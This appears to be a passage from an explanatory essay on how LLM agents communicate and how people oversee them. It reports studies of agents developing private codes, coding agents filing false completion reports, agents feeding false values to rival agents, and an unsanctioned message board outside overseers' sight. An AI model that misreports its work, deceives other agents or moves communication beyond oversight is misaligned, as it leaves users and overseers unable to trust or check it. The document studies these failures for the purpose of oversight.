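Here `x` is the question, `y` the correct answer and `z` the reasoning, while `π` gives the model's probabilities. The sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning. Suppose the question is 17 times 3. If a model always answers 51 after writing either "three seventeens make 51" or "vek lum 3", both pieces of reasoning get the full reward. Training on human examples, by contrast, penalizes the model for departing from them, and Sullivan and Koller prove that this penalty keeps the drift within a fixed limit.

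They also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that readable reasoning may therefore lower performance. The proof alone doesn't establish this, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. A model that reasoned in perfect English and never made a mistake would count as having drifted infinitely far from people, because people sometimes make mistakes. They acknowledge that the drift in the proof can come entirely from the answers. There is some practical evidence for their conclusion, though. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and its developers found that penalizing the mixing improved readability but lowered performance.

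This research concerns a model's own reasoning rather than its messages. The same logic should apply to messages if developers reward a team only for its final result, but there is only indirect evidence so far that such training makes LLM agents' messages less readable. Sullivan and Koller also found that separate training runs starting from the same model and data produced different ways of writing, so a second model with similar training may not interpret the first model's writing reliably.

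Agents can also develop a code without any training. Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, gave two agents the job of treating a cube-shaped alien. One could see the symptoms and the other had the list of treatments. When they had only 150 characters for each patient, and could discuss their earlier attempts between patients, they began to shorten their messages. Three messages from different runs mean the same thing:

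| Writer | Message |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, in a run that mostly failed | steady tone all6 from left 12g |
| Sonnet 4.6, in a more successful run | T1 lf gnt 12s |
| GPT 5.4, in a more successful run | @L12gA |

All three are requests for a gentle 12-second tone near all six faces of the alien, starting from the left. With 2,000 characters, the agents kept to English and usually succeeded. With 150, they failed in most rounds even with the discussions, and did worse without them. Two weaker open-weight models never invented a code, but one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, could partly learn one that Sonnet had developed.

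A strict limit on message length was enough to make these agents develop codes, even though nobody had asked them to hide anything. This is a reason for caution about shortening messages to save tokens. Newcomers learned the codes better when they had seen more earlier rounds, and they sometimes asked what a term meant. People could also study earlier rounds and ask about terms, and a record of the discussions in which the agents agreed on their terms would probably help.

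### Readable but wrong

A message in plain English can also misdescribe what its author did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37 percent), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

In one session, a user reported that some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist before other programs looked for them. The code did nothing, because every command in it began with a comment and it discarded any command that did. The wording of the agent's message did not reveal the mistake, which the user discovered by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

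Such errors needn't be lies. *MCAIR* (2026) treats a false report of completion as a mismatch between the report and the recorded actions, not as evidence of intent. The reports in Yang and colleagues' study were mainly for developers, but agents that resume the work later also rely on them.

Agents with competing interests have more reason to mislead one another. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent told another how much various targets were worth, and the second agent had only that information to choose by. Of 128 reported values, 72 were false. The second agent picked targets with inflated values, which left the valuable ones for the first. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending businesses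 in a simulation. A classifier labelled 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, including some in each of the 20 runs. Anyone could have read these emails, but recognizing a false price or promise requires information from outside the email.

### Who catches the errors?

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* found that a wrong message can outweigh the receiving agent's own evidence, so the recipient is often a poor reviewer. A separate reviewer does better if it can compare the message with what happened. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report along with the record of the agent's work. With guidance on the usual kinds of false claim, it scored 93 percent on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. It scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

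Models that review agents' messages also make mistakes. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), agents planned a trip while one of them had the wrong airport. If another agent pointed this out, its message also mentioned the wrong airport, so a model looking for contradictions with the facts could count the correction as an error. This made the agent that caught the problem look as unreliable as the one that caused it.

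Checking the work itself avoids some of these difficulties. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a system for translating programs into Rust in which a worker reports a fixed status such as `DONE`, and a separate validator then tests that claim against set criteria for a correct result. The one-word status gives the validator a definite claim to test, though it is no more trustworthy than a paragraph.

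Human reviewers can do the same checks, but they soon run out of time. Suppose each of the 999 helpers in Anthropic's Fermat project had written 20 notes of 150 words. At 240 words a minute, one person would need about 208 hours to read them all. The project took 28.7 hours, so eight people would have had to read without a break just to keep up, and checking the notes would have taken longer. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that oversight fails once agents make decisions faster than people can verify them. The argument is theoretical and has not been tested by experiment, but the reading-time estimate supports it. Reviewers also have to know that a channel exists. In August 2026, METR reported an incident that included an unsanctioned message board. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) cites that incident as a reason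 to study unplanned coordination.

### Comparing the four kinds of record

The table compares prose, structured messages, validated logs such as PatchBoard's and latent messages on the four properties that Priya's handoff needed:

| | Parseable | Readable | Faithful | Attributable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prose** | Not reliably, without a language model | Yes, unless there is too much of it or the agents use a private code | Not guaranteed, but people can compare it with the work | Only if the delivery software records the sender |
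| **Structured messages** | Yes | Yes, for someone who knows what the fields mean | Not guaranteed, but programs can compare fields with other records | Only if the delivery software records the sender |
| **Validated logs** | Yes | Yes, with the same knowledge | Not guaranteed, because the checks cover form and permission | Yes, for every accepted change |
| **Latent messages** | Only as numbers, since their meaning requires a compatible model | No, though a trained reader can answer preset questions | Not guaranteed, and hard to check | Only if the delivery software records the sender |

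A developer could send prose alongside a latent message for people to read. But the migration agent might act on the latent message while Priya reads the prose, and the two might differ about billing. Wang and colleagues' reader checks for such mismatches, but somebody would have to think of asking it about the ban.
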